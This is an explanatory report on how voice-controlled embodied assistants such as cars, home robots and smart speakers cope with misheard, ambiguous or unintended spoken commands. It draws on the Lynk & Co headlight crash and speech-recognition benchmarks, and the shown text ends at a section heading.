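# How embodied assistants should handle misheard or ambiguous spoken commands with irreversible effects

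## What can go wrong between a spoken command and a physical act?

An embodied assistant is a machine that takes spoken requests and acts on the physical world, such as a home robot, a powered wheelchair or a car's voice assistant. Speech suits these machines because it leaves the user's hands and eyes free, and for some disabled people it is the only practical control. But the machine may mishear the words, hear them correctly but misjudge what the speaker wanted, or respond to speech that wasn't meant for it. A mistake wastes a few seconds if the machine only plays music, but if it moves an arm or cuts the power to something, it can do damage that no later command can repair. Designers therefore have to decide when a machine should carry out a spoken command at once and when it should hold back.

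### The Lynk & Co crash

On 25 February 2026, a Lynk & Co Z20, a compact electric SUV, hit a guardrail on a dark highway in China after its voice assistant switched off the headlights. According to the owner's social-media account, summarised in Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026), a spoken command to turn off the reading light inside the car also turned off the headlights, and attempts to turn them back on failed before the crash. At least one of those attempts was spoken. InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed* gives the assistant's reply as "operation could not be completed", and CleanTechnica's *Cars Shouldn't Control Critical Safety Systems With Chatbots* (2026) gives it as "This function is temporarily unavailable". These are probably two translations of the same Chinese sentence.

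The company confirmed only part of this. On 26 February, Mu Jun, deputy general manager of Lynk & Co's sales company, confirmed on the Chinese social network Weibo that a voice command had mistakenly switched off the headlights of a moving Z20 the night before, according to Gasgoo's *Voice command mistakenly switches off headlights during night driving*. He apologised and announced a software update, sent to the cars over the air, that allows only a manual control to switch off the headlights while the car is moving. The company did not formally recall the cars, according to Caixin Global's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026). The wording of the command and the failed attempts to relight the headlights come only from the owner's account, but a dashcam video on Weibo shows the collision, according to Ismail's *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling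 Headlights With a Voice Command* (2026).

The time of the crash is less certain. CleanTechnica puts it at 1:00 AM, and Internet Info Agency's *Lynk & Co Z20 Headlight Glitch Causes Crash; Emergency OTA Fix Deployed* (2026) in the "early hours" of the 25th. Mu Jun's "night of February 25" could also mean that evening, but the early hours fit his phrase and are more likely. Accounts also disagree about who spoke. Most name the driver, but Gasgoo's *When Voice Can Turn Off Headlights, Who Controls Safety?* (2026) reports that a passenger set off the command by accident.

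None of these accounts gives a technical reason why the spoken attempt to relight failed, and Mu Jun did not offer one in the post as Global Times quotes it. Owners of the brand told Gasgoo that they had known about the flaw for some time, and that their remedy was to pull the high-beam lever, hold it there, and eventually restart the system. If a restart was necessary, the mistaken command may have left the lighting software in a state that a second voice command could not change, but this is a guess. CleanTechnica, in an opinion piece, blames the lack of a physical headlight stalk. The two reports could both be right if the car had a lever for the high beams but no ordinary headlight switch on it. Either way, a driver who had never heard of the lever trick had few ways to turn the lights back on other than by voice.

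### From sound to movement

A spoken command passes through several steps before the machine acts. A microphone picks up sound, and the machine works out whether it includes speech intended for it, often by listening for a wake word such as "Alexa". Software called a speech recogniser then turns the speech into text. Another component interprets the text, for example by identifying which lights the speaker means and whether to turn them on or off. A planner chooses the actions and their order, and a controller turns the plan into motor commands or electrical signals. *EarlyCommit* (Khan, 2026) describes the usual robot as waiting for the speaker to finish, transcribing the speech, and only then deciding what to do.

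Errors can also occur after the robot has interpreted the command. *SafeMind* (2025), which addresses household hazards, splits a robot into a planner that writes high-level steps and an executor that turns them into low-level actions. It adds a checking module that, among other tasks, identifies which of the two made a mistake. *STAGE* (2026) examines robots that interpret an instruction correctly but then propose an action that does not match it, which can happen even with a perfect transcript.

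The Z20's error probably arose in interpreting the words. InsideEVs reports that the system apparently took a request about the reading lamps as a request about all the car's lights. Tests by owners of other cars make this explanation more plausible. Ismail reports that on some models, a specific command to switch off the headlights failed while the car was moving, but a vague one about "all lights" worked. Internet Info Agency's *Multiple Smart Car Brands Exposed for Voice-Activated Headlight Malfunction* (2026) names Zeekr models and the Deepal S05 among the cars whose lights went off, whereas Tesla and Xiaomi cars required the driver to park first.

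The pattern suggests that some makers had put their safeguard in the wrong place. A filter that blocks the phrase "turn off the headlights" misses other commands that have the same effect. A check placed just before the lights go out does not depend on the wording. Gasgoo describes such a check, which rejects the command or asks for a second confirmation based on the car's speed and the time of day. This report calls this kind of check an action gate, a separate step that determines whether a proposed action goes ahead, waits, prompts a question or is dropped.

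*Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "commitment boundary" for the point that the gate should guard. Before it, the machine's guesses about the words, the intention and the addressee can all change without consequence. After it, one guess has become a stored fact, a plan, or a request that is ready to run. The boundary need not fall where the speaker stops talking, because the machine may still lack the evidence to act. Xu and colleagues also say that after acting, the machine should observe the result, compare it with what the user intended, repair any mismatch and tell the user the current state. By the owner's account, the Z20 failed at this stage too, because it only told the driver that it could not restore the lights.

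### Five faults

A command is misheard when the recogniser gets its words wrong. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (Latif, Sandu and colleagues, 2026), a position article about voice agents, gives an example in which confusing "fifteen" and "fifty" sends a parcel to the wrong address. In a kitchen, the same mistake would leave a dish in the oven for fifty minutes instead of fifteen. The mistake is dangerous because the wrong command is about as sensible as the right one, so there is no obvious reason for later steps to stop it. How often the recogniser mishears commands varies a good deal with the speaker and the room.

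A command can be heard correctly and still be ambiguous, with several readings that lead to different actions. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (2026), by Rachman, Lemon and Brady, imagines humanoid robots in a care home in 2036 and opens with the command "Run me a bath—nice and toasty". "Toasty" doesn't specify a temperature, and water that one resident enjoys could scald another. The Z20 case is similar but doesn't quite fit, because hardly anyone would take "reading light" to include the headlights. "Turn off all lights", said in a moving car, is fully ambiguous because the words cover the headlights but the speaker almost certainly means only the cabin lights.

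A machine may also act on side talk, which is speech near it that the speaker meant for someone else. In 2018, an Amazon Echo smart speaker in Portland, Oregon, recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. Amazon's statement, which Pullen (2018) reprints in *Amazon Explains Why Woman's Amazon Alexa Device Randomly Recorded*, describes four successive errors. The device woke at a word that sounded like "Alexa", then interpreted the conversation that followed as a request to send a message. It asked aloud who should receive the message and interpreted more of the conversation as a name in the contact list. When it asked whether that name was right, it interpreted further conversation as "right". This explanation is Amazon's own, and the company called the event "very, very rare". Although an Echo can't move or handle objects, nobody could recall the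 recording once it was sent.

Side talk, or speech not meant for the assistant, is a separate problem from mishearing, because even a perfect transcript would not show whom the words were for. Latif and colleagues cite a test in which an audio language model chose the correct tool in 96–97% of ordinary cases, but correctly stayed silent in only 1% of cases when the same command came from a different speaker. They treat the benchmark as preliminary, and it concerns software agents without bodies.

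The fourth fault is acting before the speaker has finished. People correct themselves mid-sentence, as in "Fifty, sorry, fifteen." A machine that sets the oven timer at "fifty" has done the wrong thing, even though it recognised every word up to that moment. Latif and colleagues report that mishandling such self-corrections is among the most consistent failures when voice agents call tools. Acting early can save time, though. In Khan's example, a person asks for "the red cup" and goes on describing it. If only one red cup is on the table, a human helper knows which cup is meant at the sixth of 21 words, with more than four seconds of speech remaining. A robot that starts to reach at that point saves most of those seconds, and it can easily pull back if the speaker says "no, the blue one". If it had poured the cup's contents down the sink, it could not undo the mistake.

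Finally, a command may be unsafe even when the machine hears it correctly, its meaning is clear, and it comes from the person the machine serves. For example, someone might tell a kitchen robot to start the blender and then put in the fruit, an order of steps that SafeMind uses as an example of a plan that breaks a safety rule. The hazard often comes from the surroundings rather than the words. "Turn on the stove" is harmless until someone has left a tea towel on the ring. *RoboSafe* (2025) reports that embodied agents without safety guardrails were extremely vulnerable to such context-dependent hazards. A guest who says "unlock the door" roughly fits here too. The command is clear and meant for the machine, but the guest may have no right to give it.

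Keeping the five apart is useful in practice because evidence against one is weak evidence about the others. Latif and colleagues illustrate this by counting an action as correct only if the speech was for the machine, the speaker had the authority to ask, and the machine recovered the content. These three conditions don't cover the tea towel example, and even they are less likely to hold together than the transcript alone suggests. If each holds with 95% probability, independently of the others, all three hold only about 86% of the time.

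### What makes an action irreversible

Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day. The number of mistakes doesn't show how serious they are, because much depends on whether anyone can correct them. Putting a hundred towels in the wrong drawer is a nuisance, but giving someone one wrong pill could kill them.

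In this report, an irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can reasonably undo in the time available. The Z20 shows why the time available matters. Headlights are easy to turn back on, so the mistake would have been harmless in a garage, but on a dark highway the driver had only a few seconds to correct it. Reports describe the car only as travelling fast. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 28 metres every second. If a driver takes two seconds to say "turn the headlights on" and the assistant responds one second later, which is roughly the delay users prefer according to Khan, the car travels more than 80 metres in the dark, even if the command works.

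The definition of an irreversible effect should take into account the money and patience needed to undo it, because with enough of both people can reverse a great deal. A family can replace a carpet after a robot spills bleach on it, but few would call the spill reversible. A grocery order triggered by a television advertisement is much easier to deal with, since someone can cancel it or use the groceries.

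Whether an action is irreversible depends on the situation, so a list of dangerous verbs is not enough to identify irreversible actions. Unlocking the door is easy to reverse while the family is at home, but perhaps impossible to reverse once a stranger has walked in. Lynk & Co's update follows this logic, since the ban on switching off the headlights by voice applies only while the car is moving. Reversibility also depends on the means of recovery. A prominent physical switch would have made the same software error easier to reverse, because the driver could have corrected it in a fraction of a second. Chinese regulators had proposed a standard on physical controls two weeks before the crash.

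### Act, ask, wait or decline

A machine that hears a doubtful command can act, ask, wait for more speech or better evidence, or decline, which means telling the speaker that it will not carry out the command. It can ask for confirmation, which checks one understood command with the speaker, or ask a clarification question, which has the speaker supply or choose missing information. Latif and colleagues list silence instead of declining. Silence is the proper response to side talk, but someone who is addressing the machine and gets no reply cannot tell whether to repeat herself or look for another way.

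An assistant can do harm by failing to act as well as by acting. By the owner's account, the Z20's assistant did both within a few seconds. It acted on a command it should have questioned, then failed to carry out one it should have obeyed instantly. A rule to decline any command involving the headlights would have prevented the first error but guaranteed the second. Lynk & Co's rule is narrower and blocks only switching them off.

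Asking a question before acting can also go wrong. The Portland Echo asked two questions, and the second was the kind of confirmation a careful designer would add. Both times the device took background talk as the answer, which gave it more apparent support for a request that nobody had made. The family seems not to have noticed the questions, and did not stop the message. Even when the speaker is listening, a question takes seconds, which is too long for a person whose sleeve is caught in a robot's gripper.

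Waiting for a complete command can be harmful in an emergency. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) describes a robot arm whose speech module passes a command to the planner only if it ends with the word "execute". This guards well against acting on half-finished sentences. In a test with three speakers and 30 commands each, the module recognised and passed on about 98% of the commands, failing only on long instructions with several steps. But if an operator shouts "move the pan off the flame" and forgets the last word, the arm does nothing. The designers made an exception for "STOP", which halts the arm at once, without "execute" or a confirming question, until the operator says "OKAY". This exception makes sense because a needless halt usually wastes only a few seconds, while a missed one may result in the loss of a hand. Halting can still be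 harmful if the gripper has already closed on someone's sleeve, because the gripper then stays closed.

The hardest case for a cautious assistant is a real emergency that sounds like background noise. Latif and colleagues' model assigns separate penalties to ignoring a genuine request and to taking a wrong action. For assistants that listen in the background and can call for help, they name false alarms and missed events as the main risks. For example, an old man who has fallen in the hallway might say "call my daughter" once, faintly, while the television is on in the next room. The recogniser has low confidence in the words, and they could equally have come from the television, so both factors favour ignoring him. But leaving him on the floor overnight could cause irreversible harm, whereas a mistaken call would take a minute of his daughter's time.

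## How often do machines mishear, and whose speech do they mishear most?

Speech recognisers make few mistakes with clear speech close to the microphone, but many more when the speaker is across a noisy room, is a small child, or has an illness that affects speech. Testers usually measure these mistakes by the word error rate. They compare the recogniser's text with a correct transcript, count the wrong, missing and added words, and divide the total by the number of words spoken. If someone says "turn off the oven in fifteen minutes" and the recogniser outputs "turn off oven in fifty minutes", one word is missing and another is wrong, which makes two errors in seven words, or 29%. The measure counts both errors equally, although the missing "the" is harmless and the wrong number could leave the oven on for 35 minutes too long.

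The word error rate can exceed 100%, because added words count as errors but the total is divided only by the number of words spoken. If someone says "stop" and the recogniser outputs "thank you for watching", one wrong word and three added ones give a rate of 400%.

### Distance and noise

Most public tests use close-up recordings, but people rarely speak close to a kitchen robot's microphone. *FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026) measures how distance and noise affect speech recognition. Fifteen people read English sentences in an echo-free chamber. The team then simulated how each recording would sound in 14 furnished rooms, including living rooms, offices and restaurants, with the speaker on average about four metres from the microphone and one or two sources of background noise. Every condition uses the same voices and sentences, so differences in the error rate come from the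 acoustics. The team keeps the test recordings private so that developers can't train on them.

Across 15 leading systems, the mean word error rate was 4.4% for the echo-free recordings, 10.1% in a room with little noise, 20.5% with moderate noise and 41.3% with heavy noise. The speech had at least 25 times the energy of the background when there was little noise, but at most four times as much, and sometimes less than the background, when noise was heavy. The systems all scored between 3.8% and 5.4% on the echo-free recordings, but ranged from 28.4% to 57.0% in heavy noise. Walking around while talking added one to three percentage points.

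Noise affected small models most. The two smallest versions of Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recogniser, get less than 10% of words wrong on clean speech. In heavy noise, their word error rates were 117% and 137%, because they inserted repeated phrases and made-up sentences in the noisy stretches. This is a problem for robot builders, since small models are the easiest to run on a robot's own computer.

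The simulated rooms are probably realistic enough for this purpose. In one office where the team also measured the real acoustics, error rates for the measured and simulated versions differed by 1.7 points on average. However, this was only one site, and Treble Technologies, which makes the simulator, helped run the study. The test also uses a single microphone channel. Many smart speakers can use several microphones to pick out a voice, so their error rates may be lower than these.

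But real requests are messier than sentences read from a list. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven widely used recognisers and found a mean English error rate of 4.1% on clean read speech and 19.9% on clean conversation. Saini and colleagues also left out commercial services that run only on their providers' servers, but these have trouble with distance and noise too. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven systems, nine of them commercial services, on audiobook sentences played in a room with a distant microphone. When several people were talking in the background, error rates ranged from 38.7% to 94.9%.

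### From words to whole commands

Designers need to know how often an assistant recognizes every word of a short household command correctly. If every word had the same chance of being misheard, independently of the others, a five-word command would be recognized correctly about 80% of the time at a 4.4% error rate (0.956⁵). This falls to 59% at an error rate of 10.1%, and to 7% at 41.3%.

These figures are only a rough guide, because errors cluster. Ten errors among 20 five-word commands spoil ten commands if each error is in a different command, but only two if all the errors are in the same two. Mansoor and colleagues found such clustering in tests of whispered messages. For the four weakest systems, five or six of the 16 messages had error rates of at least 50%, and two to four were almost entirely lost. No message failed that badly with any other system. With clustering, more commands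 get through than the simple calculation predicts, but those that fail may be unrecognizable. Many errors are also harmless, such as the lost "the" in the oven command.

Short commands can be hard to recognise. The recognisers that Tay and colleagues tested had error rates between 38.7% and 73.9% on English clips of fewer than six words. Such clips give a recogniser little sound and almost no context, and the researchers suspect that many developers drop them from their training data. The robot arm in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* did far better, failing only on long instructions. However, its speakers were deliberately giving commands, whereas Tay and colleagues' clips include casual fragments such as "hmm" and "what's up?" The error rate will probably be below 38.7% when someone speaks clearly to a robot, but designers shouldn't assume that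 "stop" is easy to recognise just because it is short.

### Whose speech suffers

*Talking to Robots* (Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) tested four speech recognisers on eight public collections of recordings that resemble what a robot might encounter. Accents alone caused little trouble, with error rates of 5.9–10.5%. The rates were 17.6–24.4% for spontaneous speech and 19.1–31.2% for noisy speech. They were much higher for children and older people, tested as one group (47.7–148.0%), and for people with speech impairments (86.1–258.5%).

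The figures above 100% come mainly from one collection of speech-therapy recordings of children with a cleft lip and palate. Many recordings are single words or syllables, so a recogniser that outputs a whole sentence scores an error rate of several hundred percent. Sometimes the recognisers got the language wrong and produced random strings of characters, most often in Arabic or Korean. Error rates on this collection ranged from 170% to 668%.

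For the designer of a voice-controlled wheelchair, for example, a figure that leaves these children out would be more useful. The impaired-speech rate appears to be a plain average over three collections. Without the cleft recordings, the average is about 44–60% for the other two, which cover people with dementia, cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that progressively weakens the muscles. Even at 44%, only about one five-word command in twenty would arrive intact, by the simple calculation above.

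Tay and colleagues give newer results for some of the same groups, including separate figures for children and older people. The table shows the range across the recognisers in each study. For Chinese, the rate counts characters instead of words.

| Speakers | Pekarek Rosin and colleagues, English | Tay and colleagues, English | Tay and colleagues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accented | 5.9–10.5% | 2.2–6.8% | 7.5–62.5% |
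| Children | not separate | 18.2–29.4% | 23.4–65.1% |
| Older people | not separate | 0.2–2.9% | 18.6–52.6% |
| Children and older people together | 47.7–148.0% | not reported | not reported |
| Speech impairments | 86.1–258.5% | not tested | not tested |

The low English error rates for older people are weak evidence about a frail 85-year-old, because that group includes anyone over 50. The Chinese recordings come from conversations among very old people, and the error rates are far higher. These rates also depend heavily on the product. Qwen2-Audio, an open model, had the lowest rate for all three Chinese groups, including 7.5% on regional accents, compared with 37.9% for the next best.

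Children's speech remains hard to recognise in both languages. Human listeners had an average error rate of only 4.7% across the whole benchmark, so the recordings are mostly intelligible. Because Tay and colleagues did not test impaired speech, their results don't show whether people with speech impairments have benefited from newer recognisers. If an assistant asks a question whenever it is unsure, the people it mishears most will also be asked the most questions.

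A person's voice can also change with the situation. Mansoor and colleagues found that Zoom's recogniser and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had almost the same error rate on ordinary speech in a quiet room, 7.4% and 7.3%. When the speaker whispered, Zoom's rate rose to 34.7% and OpenAI's to 8.8%. Most of the English recordings in the study come from one speaker, but the team repeated the whispering test with recordings of 107 people. The four systems that had lost the most whispered words in the first test lost 7–31% of them in the second, while six others lost less than 2%.

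Speech can also be lost before it reaches the recogniser, because many applications first run a speech detector that discards audio that seems to be silence. When Mansoor and colleagues put one common detector in front of Whisper, the error rate on whispered speech rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. Whispered speech is only a stand-in for the faint voice of someone lying on the floor after a fall, but a detector that discards whispers may well discard that voice too.

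### The words that matter most

An assistant could miss "could you please" in "could you please set the oven to one fifty" and still do what the speaker wanted. If it mishears "one fifty", getting the other words right is little help. The average error rate is therefore of little use for judging safety unless a designer also knows which words the assistant gets wrong.

An average error rate can hide a weakness with names. Mansoor and colleagues had one person read 106 messages aloud, and every system they tested got names right less often than other words. Deepgram had the largest gap, getting 81.4% of name words right and 91.1% of the others. This was the only gap that remained statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of comparisons. Names made up only 183 of the 10,776 words, so the gap added 0.2 points to Deepgram's overall error rate. A buyer comparing averages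 would hardly notice that difference, but an assistant asked to call Anna may call Hannah instead.

In many of the same study's number errors, the system heard the number correctly but wrote it in a different format from the script, such as "seven" for "7". These errors are not evidence that recognisers often confuse quantities. Tests that follow the speech through to an action give better evidence about wrong values.

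Negation can depend on a single sound. Tay and colleagues give an example in which "no I can" became "no I can't". In a home, the opposite error might be more dangerous. If the recogniser drops "don't" from "don't unlock the door", it gets only one word in four wrong but reverses the instruction.

Systems can also drop words from the end of a command without leaving an obvious gap. In Mansoor and colleagues' test, two systems dropped at least the last three words of four of the 16 whispered messages. If that happened to "turn on the heater for ten minutes", the assistant would receive "turn on the heater", a sensible command with no time limit.

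Recognisers also invent words. Mansoor and colleagues ran ten recordings without speech through one of OpenAI's hosted versions of Whisper, and it produced text for all ten, mostly "you" and "Thank you for watching." *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) gives an example from speech with bursts of noise between the words. The speaker said "birds that still look like a dinosaur", and the transcript had "other things about her that look like a".

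Tay and colleagues attribute some of these inventions to the language patterns that recognisers have learned. When the sound is short or incomplete, a recogniser may fill the gap with words that would probably come next. If someone's speech breaks off after "delete", for example, it might output "delete all". Because the result is fluent, a low confidence score may be the only sign of the error. Counting word errors can understate this problem. On speech that mixed Chinese with English, one commercial recogniser had an error rate of 33.7% but scored 68.4% on a measure of invented meaning.

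### Whether wrong words become wrong acts

Two studies from 2026 seem to give conflicting results on how much using speech reduces an agent's performance. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI on 278 customer-service tasks, such as exchanging an order or changing a flight. An agent succeeded only if it left the company's database in the right state. GPT-5, using text, completed 85% of the tasks. The voice agents completed 31–51% when the caller had an American accent and there was no background noise, and 26–38% with noise, varied accents and interruptions.

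In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) found much smaller losses. They took written tests of tool calling, in which a model chooses a software function and fills in its details, and turned the requests into synthetic speech. On one test, switching from text to voice lowered three models' scores by between 1.8 and 4.8 points. The team tested background noise on only one model, Qwen3-Omni, and its accuracy fell modestly.

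The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they make different comparisons. Laskar and colleagues compared each model with itself. Ray and colleagues compared voice agents, which have to keep up with a conversation, with GPT-5, which can reason as long as it needs before answering. They also tested GPT-4.1, a text model without that extra reasoning. It completed 54% of the tasks, only three percentage points more than the best voice agent in clean conditions. Much of the gap between GPT-5 and the voice agents may therefore come from weaker reasoning rather than mishearing.

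Ivry, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress* that testers can only tell whether noise caused a low score by running the same task with and without the noise. When Ray and colleagues did this for the retail tasks, noise alone lowered the agents' scores by an average of four points, interruptions and other features of live conversation by seven, and accents by ten. The effect of accents ranged from one point for Google's agent to 18 for xAI's.

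Noise may matter more for a home robot than Laskar and colleagues' results suggest, because the noise they added had only mild effects. Even at its loudest, it raised a recogniser's error rate on their recordings only from 3–5% to 4–8%, far below the 41.3% that Saini and colleagues found for distant speech in heavy noise. Both agent studies also used synthetic voices, which can be much easier to recognise than real ones. When Tay and colleagues generated synthetic versions of their recordings of children, Whisper's error rate was 3.7% on the synthetic versions and 21.7% on the originals.

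Laskar and colleagues examined cases in which a model handled a request correctly as text but failed when it was spoken. In 40–57% of these cases, depending on the model, it chose the right function and field but filled in the wrong value, such as "fifty" instead of "fifteen". In another 26–37%, it either called a function when none was needed or failed to call one when it should have. Their second test measures how accurately a model identifies whether a request needs a function call. Qwen3-Omni correctly identified 92.7% of the spoken requests that needed one, but only 43.9% of those that did not.

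Ambiguous wording reduced accuracy more than speech did. When Laskar and colleagues made text requests ambiguous, accuracy fell by 24.6 points for Qwen3-Omni and 14.9 for a Gemini model, without any audio involved. Perfect speech recognition would not fix this. Ray and colleagues reviewed 91 failed conversations and also found that transcription errors were only part of the problem. On tasks that most agents failed even with clean audio, they traced 13 failures to the agent's reasoning and 10 to its transcription. On tasks that most agents failed only in realistic conditions, they traced 16 to each.

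A single misheard word can still ruin a long task. Ray and colleagues' agents often got stuck at the start because they could not take down a customer's name or email address, even when the customer spelled it out. *SpeechGym* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-Omni in full spoken conversations. The model lost only 1.8 points in Laskar and colleagues' study, but it misheard a value in 32% of these conversations. It made the equivalent mistake in only 2% of text conversations. Training on spoken tasks raised the model's success rate on Ray and colleagues' benchmark from 24% to 53%.

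In customer service, many misheard values do limited harm because the database rejects them. If an agent mishears one digit of an order number, the lookup will probably find nothing, and the agent has to try again. A home has fewer such checks. For example, an oven timer will accept fifty minutes when the speaker said fifteen.

Context can repair some errors before they reach that point. *RealWebAssist* (2025) tested an agent that carries out people's spoken requests on websites. Background noise raised the word error rate from 1.4% to 28.1%, but lowered the share of tasks completed by only 1.9 percentage points. The paper presents this as a sign that the agent could often work out what people meant. However, the agent completed only about 8% of its tasks without the noise, so it lost nearly a quarter of its successes.

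The evidence from robots is thinner. *VLAS* (2025) found that a model trained directly on spoken robot commands controlled an object-handling robot better than models that relied on a separate recogniser, and it attributes the difference to recognition errors that carried through to the robot's actions. *Speech-to-Trajectory* (2025) altered 925 movement commands in each of three ways. The robot's software coped well when one important word was missing, but its accuracy fell significantly when the command was cut short or included another speaker's words. In one of the paper's examples, "move forward five metres" loses its last word, which leaves the robot to work out the unit. If the speaker meant centimetres and the robot guessed metres, it could crash through a glass door.

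## How can a machine tell that a command is uncertain?

An embodied assistant has no correct transcript to compare with its own, so it can only estimate whether it has understood a command. Before an irreversible action, it needs to estimate whether the recogniser got the words right and whether the speaker was addressing the machine, was entitled to give the order, and had finished speaking. Clear words can still have two readings, which the language model that interprets the command has to detect. Most of the evidence on these estimates comes from recordings, synthetic speech and text, not from robots in homes.

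### Confidence in the words

A modern recogniser writes its transcript in tokens, each a word or part of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and usually outputs the most probable one. That token's probability is the simplest measure of confidence. If "fifteen" gets 0.55 and "fifty" gets 0.40, the transcript will contain "fifteen", but the probabilities show that "fifty" came close.

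A confidence score is a sound basis for decisions only if it is calibrated, meaning it matches how often the recogniser is right. Of the words scored 0.8, about 80% should be correct. To check this, researchers sort words into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of words that are correct. If a bin of 100 words has an average confidence of 0.9 but only 75 are correct, the gap is 0.15. The expected calibration error is the average gap across the bins, weighted by the number of words in each.

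Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, measured how noise affects the confidence of one English version of Whisper. They played it 400 sentences at 29 noise levels, using a noise with the pitch range and rhythm of speech but no words. Word errors rose rapidly once the noise had more energy than the speech. Calibration, meaning how well the confidence scores matched actual accuracy, got much worse only when the noise had roughly three to ten times the energy of the speech. So between these noise levels, Whisper makes many mistakes, but its scores still give some warning of them.

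Low confidence is not a reliable warning of errors in louder noise. In the noisiest conditions, where the noise had at least three times the energy of the speech, 11.1% of all tokens were wrong but had a confidence above 0.7. Few kitchens are that loud, but such errors still made up 5.0% of tokens when the speech had three to ten times the energy of the noise.

Huo and colleagues reduced this overconfidence without changing the recogniser. They trained a small network to flag suspicious tokens, then lowered the confidence of those tokens with temperature scaling, which divides the recogniser's raw scores by a number greater than one before converting them into probabilities. This brings the candidates' probabilities closer together. For example, if two candidates have raw scores that differ by 2, the better one gets a probability of 0.88. Dividing the scores by 2 lowers this to 0.73. In the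 noisiest conditions, the method cut the share of confidently wrong tokens from 11.1% to 6.6%, and the expected calibration error from 0.086 to 0.036.

Better calibration did little to separate right words from wrong ones, though. Suppose the confidence threshold is set so that the share of wrong tokens accepted equals the share of correct tokens rejected. For Whisper, that share was about 25% even in the mildest noise. In the noisiest conditions, it was 28.8% before recalibration and 27.8% after. An assistant that queried every token below such a threshold would miss about a quarter of the errors and needlessly query about a quarter of the correct tokens. If each correct word had a 75% chance of passing, independently of the others, a five-word command with no errors would pass without a query only 24% of the time.

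How a designer combines the scores also matters. In their tests on recordings, Latif and colleagues averaged the confidence of all the tokens in a command. In "turn off the oven in fifteen minutes", if "fifteen" has a confidence of 0.5 and the other six words have 0.99, the average is still 0.92, although the machine could have the duration wrong half the time. For an irreversible action, it seems safer to use the lowest score among the words that determine what the machine will do. Even this would miss a dropped word. If the recogniser leaves out "don't", there is no token to score, and the remaining words may all have high confidence.

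A second recogniser can catch some of these errors. Latif and colleagues propose turning the agreement between several recognisers into a number between 0 and 1. If there are N recognisers and a share pⱼ of them output candidate j, the agreement is

1 + (Σ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log N.

The agreement score equals 1 if all the recognisers output the same words and 0 if each outputs something different. If two of three recognisers output "fifteen" and the third outputs "fifty", the score is 0.42. Khan uses a version of this with a single recogniser. Whisper transcribes the growing recording again every 0.3 seconds, and the system accepts a word only when two transcripts in a row agree on it.

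Agreement between recognisers should help most with errors peculiar to one system, such as the false phrases Whisper outputs during silence. It should help less with voices that all recognisers transcribe poorly, such as children's, because several systems may make the same mistake. Latif and colleagues tested agreement only in simulation, so how much it would help in a real home is unclear.

### Guessing from context

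If a friend making a salad asks for something that sounds like "potato", most people would use the context and pass the tomato. *SIFToM* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a robot assistant a similar ability. A language model converts Whisper's transcript of the command into a goal for the robot, such as fetching a tomato, and gives the goal a probability. If the probability is high enough, the robot accepts the goal. Otherwise, the system uses the person's actions to infer which task they are probably doing and which part they might want to hand over. It then multiplies the probability of each goal given the words by its probability given the actions, and picks the goal with the highest product.

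Suppose the words alone favour the potato by 55 to 45, but the person's actions are nine times as likely if they want the tomato as if they want the potato. The combined odds are 405 to 55 in favour of the tomato, a probability of about 88%.

The team tested the system in a simulated home. Five people recorded 280 instructions, and the researchers made noisy, accented and mispronounced versions of them, for a total of 3,080 recordings. Whisper and a language model found the right goal 64% of the time, and a system that used only the person's actions found it 44% of the time. Combining the two raised accuracy to 74%. Human listeners who had a description of the actions reached 80%. The word error rate of the transcripts stayed at 39%, so all of the gain came from interpreting them differently. The researchers also tried the system on a real mobile robot that helped to prepare breakfast.

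The robot still chose the wrong goal about a quarter of the time, and it had no way to ask. It always picked the most likely goal, even if another was almost as likely. That may be fine for fetching a tomato, which the robot can put back. Before an irreversible action, a designer could have the robot ask a question when the two most likely goals have similar probabilities.

A harder problem is that context favours whatever people usually want. Imagine a cook who has put a tray of biscuits next to the oven, smells gas, and says "turn the oven off" just as a pan clatters over the last word. The tray suggests that she said "on", so the robot could be very confident in the wrong command. Context probably misleads most when a request is unusual, as requests often are in an emergency.

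Language models can make the same kind of mistake when they correct transcripts without seeing the room. Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification*, found that general-purpose models given a plain instruction to correct the text often introduced more errors than they fixed. One model changed "hask capacity" to "task capacity", which is more fluent but still wrong. When another transcript ended at "by saying", the model added a quotation nobody had spoken. An assistant that did this with "turn on the heater for" might make up the number of minutes.

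Fang and colleagues reduced such errors with a series of checks. The model first decides whether the transcript contains an error. If so, it locates the doubtful word, considers its pronunciation, lists similar-sounding alternatives and chooses one. The system keeps the original text unless the model completes every step. With these checks, GPT-4o lowered the error rate by up to 21% on Chinese recordings and up to 11.4% on the harder English ones. But the corrected transcripts contained more added words. In one test on the harder English recordings, the total error rate fell from 9.52% to 8.45%, while added words rose from 0.93% to 1.20% of the words spoken.

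Added words are a serious problem for a machine that acts on commands, because they can create an instruction the speaker never gave. Correction can also hide evidence of an error. For example, changing "hask" to "task" replaces an obvious mistake with a word that looks normal. A safer design would keep the original transcript and its confidence scores, and record which words the model changed. If a command makes sense only after correction, the machine should probably confirm it before doing anything irreversible.

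### Who was speaking, and to whom

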